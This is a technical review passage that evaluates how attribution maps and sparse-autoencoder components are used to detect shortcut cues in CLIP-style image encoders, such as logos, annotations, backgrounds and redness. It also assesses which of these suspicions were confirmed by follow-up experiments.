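### X-rays with writing on them

PubMedCLIP is a convolutional CLIP encoder fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on its image vectors. All the positive X-rays came from a GitHub collection, while 94% of the negative ones in the training set came from the US National Institutes of Health.

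The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the negative GitHub images as COVID-19. The test set contained only 25 negative GitHub images, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

Kauffmann and colleagues show two pairs of COVID-positive X-rays in which BiLRP attributes the similarity to text-like annotations present in both images. They conclude that reliance on text made it hard for the classifier to separate positive from negative GitHub images.

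The evidence for that explanation comes from the map. The accuracy figures show that the classifier did badly on one source, but any cue that distinguishes GitHub from NIH images, such as contrast or cropping, could have caused this. Painting over the annotations and encoding the X-rays again would show whether the annotations were the cause, but the main article reports no such test.

### Logos and faces

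Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers on image vectors from OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. BiLRP attributed CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks to a written logo in the lower left corner. For pictures of fish, it attributed the similarity to the people in the pictures, especially their faces.

They tested the first suspicion by inserting a logo into every truck photograph. To test the second, they kept only the fish photographs that also showed people and rebalanced the classes. The table compares CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained without text, and with an ordinary classifier of the same design. All values are accuracies in percent.

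| Model | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without text channels | 85.2 | 85.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary classifier | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo result is convincing because two experiments support it. Adding the logo hurt CLIP's performance much more than the other models', and removing the early-layer channels that responded most to text almost eliminated the drop. But the encoder without those channels did just as well on the original photographs. CLIP's vectors must therefore contain enough information about the trucks themselves for the classifier to identify them without the logo, even though the logo could mislead it.

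The evidence about faces is much weaker. CLIP lost 2.7 percentage points on pictures with people, but the ordinary classifier lost 2.0. Kauffmann and colleagues describe all three encoders as unresponsive to fish features, but a classifier trained on CLIP's vectors distinguished 16 kinds of fish with 83.8% accuracy even when the presence of a person no longer helped. BiLRP shows which features contribute most to the similarity of two vectors, and a trained classifier can use features that contribute little to it.

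### Blocking one cluster at a time

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, asked how often CLIP's mistakes come from the background. Their method, cluster-based concept importance, works on similarity scores in four steps:

1. Encode the picture and group its patch tokens into clusters of similar tokens. Their example pictures have seven clusters.
2. For each cluster, block all attention to its patches in every layer and compute the score again.
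3. Subtract the new score from the original one to get the drop Δs_k.
4. Give every patch in cluster k the value w_k = Δs_k / Σ_j Δs_j.

The method did well on deletion and insertion tests. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, its area under the deletion curve was 0.181 and its insertion area was 0.418, compared with 0.246 and 0.384 for Grad-ECLIP. When CLIP had to find the right COCO photograph for a caption within its top five results, the deletion area fell from 0.267 to 0.106. These tests suit the method because it also works by hiding regions and measuring the effect. The older methods' ImageNet scores match those in Zhao and colleagues' study to three decimals, so the comparison is fair only if both studies filled the deleted pixels in the same way.

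Clustering adds its own assumptions. If the tokens for the "iPod" label and the apple's skin fall into one cluster, the map cannot separate them. Every patch also gets its cluster's full value, so a large cluster looks more important than a small one with the same effect on the score.

The division in step 4 can reverse the map. Suppose blocking one cluster lowers the score by 0.01, blocking another raises it by 0.02, and blocking the rest has no effect. The drops are 0.01 and −0.02, which add up to −0.01. Dividing each drop by that sum gives the helpful cluster a value of −1 and the harmful one a value of +2.

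### Does the background cause the mistakes?

Agarwal and colleagues used these maps to re-examine CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into easy and hard sets by CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is meant to show animals against unusual backgrounds, so the background might seem to explain the whole difference in accuracy.

The errors were sorted automatically. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines objects named in a text, separated foreground from background in each picture. An error counted as background-driven if the map for CLIP's wrong answer overlapped more with the background than with the foreground. For the other errors, GPT-4o judged from the class names alone whether the right and wrong classes look similar.

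CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors, respectively, counted as background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore affected 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, and account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusions between similar-looking classes made up 60.4% of errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a model relies on backgrounds, because the easy and hard photographs also differ in pose, viewpoint and size.

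They are probably right about that, but their count may understate how often the background causes errors. As with the dog and its collar, the region that most affects one class's score may not be the region that determines which of two classes scores higher. If grassland leads CLIP to mistake a jaguar for a cheetah, the map for "cheetah" can still peak on the animal, so the error counts as foreground-driven. *Beyond Mean Foils*, which blocks attention to regions in much the same way, found that the most important region for one class often matters even more to another.

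The foreground masks have the same bias. Agarwal and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM with the class name and "foreground objects", so a bucket beside the animal counts as foreground even if the encoder uses it as a shortcut. The outlines are accurate, since the masks overlapped with human-made ones by 93% on 12,419 ImageNet photographs, but this doesn't establish which objects belong in the foreground.

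### Changing the background instead

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a set of 396,000 images made from ImageNet photographs of 33 kinds of object. An image editor placed each object in front of 20 backgrounds, including a desert, a railway track and a living room. Other programs then changed the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation.

The new backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8%, to 52.2%. This is a loss of about 16 percentage points if the 23.8% is relative to the original accuracy, or about 24 if it is not. Based on the maps, however, only 15.6% of the errors on these pictures were background-driven, or about 7.5% of all the pictures.

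Part of this gap may come from the image editor, which could have altered the objects or made the pictures look unnatural. Another likely reason is that a map cannot show a cue that has been removed. If CLIP recognizes a water ouzel partly by the stream around it, moving the bird to a living room removes that cue. CLIP may then mistake the ouzel for a similar bird while the map highlights the ouzel itself, so the mistake counts as foreground-driven even though the change of background caused it.

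Even without a map, the predictions give clearer evidence that backgrounds influence them. Each background appears with the same 33 kinds of object, yet the most frequent predictions for images with railway tracks in the background include "bullet train" and "freight car", which are not among the 33.

Agarwal and colleagues compared 18 encoders on COVAR, including several versions of SigLIP. The table shows six of them, with accuracies and the share of errors that the maps attribute to the background, both in percent:

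| Encoder | Training data | New backgrounds, accuracy | Background errors | Smaller objects, accuracy | Background errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
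| ViT-H/14 (378 pixels) | DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |

Shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of background errors for most encoders. Some of this increase may come from the patch grid. If the scene around a 112-pixel-wide object becomes eight times as wide, the object shrinks to 14 pixels, narrower than one 16-pixel patch of a ViT-B/16. Any cluster that contains the object is then mostly background.

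The paper also concludes that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on backgrounds. The DataComp encoders fit this, but OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches than its ViT-B/16, had a smaller share of background errors on seven of COVAR's eight subsets.

### Cues without a location

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unexpected cues in CLIP's class token. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few learned components, in this case at most 64 of 30,000. People can then look at the images that activate a component most strongly and try to name what those images have in common.

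Each component j gets credit for a similarity score s according to

R_j = a_j ∂s/∂a_j,

where a_j is its activation. This estimates how much the score would fall without the component. Dreyer and colleagues tested the estimate by switching off the ten highest-ranked components one after another, and the scores fell much faster than when they switched off active components at random.

To find suspicious cases, they recorded how much credit each component usually receives in pictures of a class. They then searched for pictures of other things that scored highly for that class, and flagged any component whose credit was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After checking these by hand, they reported 232 cases in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16.

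They also measured how often a true picture of the class scored higher than one of the misleading pictures, and whether fuller prompts with descriptions improved this rate:

| Kind of failure | Cases | Change with fuller prompts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +15.1 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +5.5 |
| Words written in the picture | 21 | +11.7 |
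| Misleading visual cues | 57 | −0.5 |

Changing the prompt tests the first two kinds. If a fuller description of the bird separates cranes from construction machines, the word "crane" alone was at least part of the problem. For written words, the improvement shows that the prompt matters, but not how much the writing contributed. The last group did not improve, as expected for a visual cue, but this does not confirm the cue.

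Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize melanoma from the image vectors of WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions. Two of its most influential components seemed to respond to red or pink backgrounds and counted against melanoma. When the researchers doubled the red values in the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

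They then trained a second classifier on vectors shifted at random along the direction associated with red. The same recolouring lowered its score on melanomas by only 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the first classifier. Together, the two experiments confirm that redness misled the first classifier, but they do not establish that the redness had to be in the background, because the recolouring also changed the lesion. A heat map, or a test that recoloured only the surrounding skin, would help determine this.

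### Maps as illustrations and as measurements

Most papers use maps in a supporting role and do not set out to investigate shortcuts. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* mainly studies whether training on longer texts helps a model match images with detailed descriptions. Its model, which was built from BLIP, found the right description for 66.1% of the pictures in one test, compared with 49.5% for BLIP. The paper's supplement shows gradient maps of five models on four pictures, mainly as an illustration.

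The maps are an illustration and support very little. The paper blurs each map so that a single bright pixel becomes a spot about 26 pixels wide, which partly explains why the maps look spread out. It also rescales each map separately. The highlighted regions include inscriptions and signs mentioned in the descriptions, but Gong and colleagues found that such maps for CLIP hardly change with the prompt. Repeating the maps with the description of a different picture would have been a simple way to check whether that is true here.

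The paper could have compared its model's maps with BLIP's to show what the longer training texts changed. Its training changed only the text encoder, so both models turn a picture into exactly the same image vector, and any difference between their maps must come from the text.

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use maps as data. They trained one group of transformers to classify birds and another to write captions for the same photographs, then fine-tuned both to classify birds. Both groups ended up as ordinary classifiers, and the caption training was not contrastive. Final accuracy was similar, at 85.7% and 84.7%.

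Kibria and Lafond scored the maps of the whole test set for both faithfulness and localization. The table shows averages for maps that combine attention with gradients, and adds the difference between the two masking results:

| Measure | Classification first | Captions first |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, most important regions hidden first (lower is better) | 0.176 | 0.133 |
| Confidence, least important regions hidden first (higher is better) | 0.772 | 0.705 |
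| Difference (higher is better) | 0.595 | 0.572 |
| Share of importance on the background | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| Importance of annotated bird parts relative to the rest of the bird | 1.13 | 1.22 |

They interpret the first row as evidence of greater faithfulness after caption training. But these models also lost more confidence when the least important regions were masked, so they may simply be more sensitive to any masking. The difference between the two masking orders adjusts for this sensitivity, and it slightly favours the models trained on classification first. On a second dataset, of cats and dogs, it favours caption training, by 0.445 to 0.400.

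The localization results are more consistent. Training on captions shifted importance away from the background in two kinds of map, on two datasets and in two sizes of model. The bird captions describe only the bird, which could explain the shift for birds. That explanation fits the cats and dogs less well, because their captions also mention the surroundings. The very small p-values make the shift look more certain than it is, because they come from thousands of images but only three training runs of each kind.

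The study gives good evidence that the two kinds of training lead to different maps. Finding out whether the models also rely less on backgrounds would require a test with the backgrounds replaced. Kibria and Lafond warn that the maps do not show causes.

### Which suspicions passed a test

The studies differ most in what the researchers did after they had seen the map or the component:

| Suspicion | Follow-up | Outcome |
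|---|---|---|
| CLIP's vectors for trucks depend on logos | Added a logo, then removed text channels | Confirmed |
| Redness counts against melanoma | Recoloured pictures, then retrained the classifier | Confirmed, but not its location |
| PubMedCLIP matches X-rays by annotations | Compared accuracy between sources | Consistent, but other cues could explain it |
| CLIP's vectors for fish pictures depend on faces | Kept only pictures with people | Little more loss than an ordinary classifier |
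| Backgrounds cause few of CLIP's errors | Replaced backgrounds | Accuracy fell by more than the maps account for |
| Caption training reduces reliance on backgrounds | Masked regions in the maps' order | Backgrounds not tested |
| Five retrieval models use several regions | None | Left as pictures |

Both confirmed suspicions involve cues that a program can add to any picture in one step. Removing a face or an annotation without leaving a trace takes more work, so the confirmed cues may not be the most common or the most harmful. Westerhoff and colleagues nevertheless painted over the handwriting in 1,162 photographs. Doing the same to PubMedCLIP's X-rays would directly test whether the writing on them made the vectors similar.
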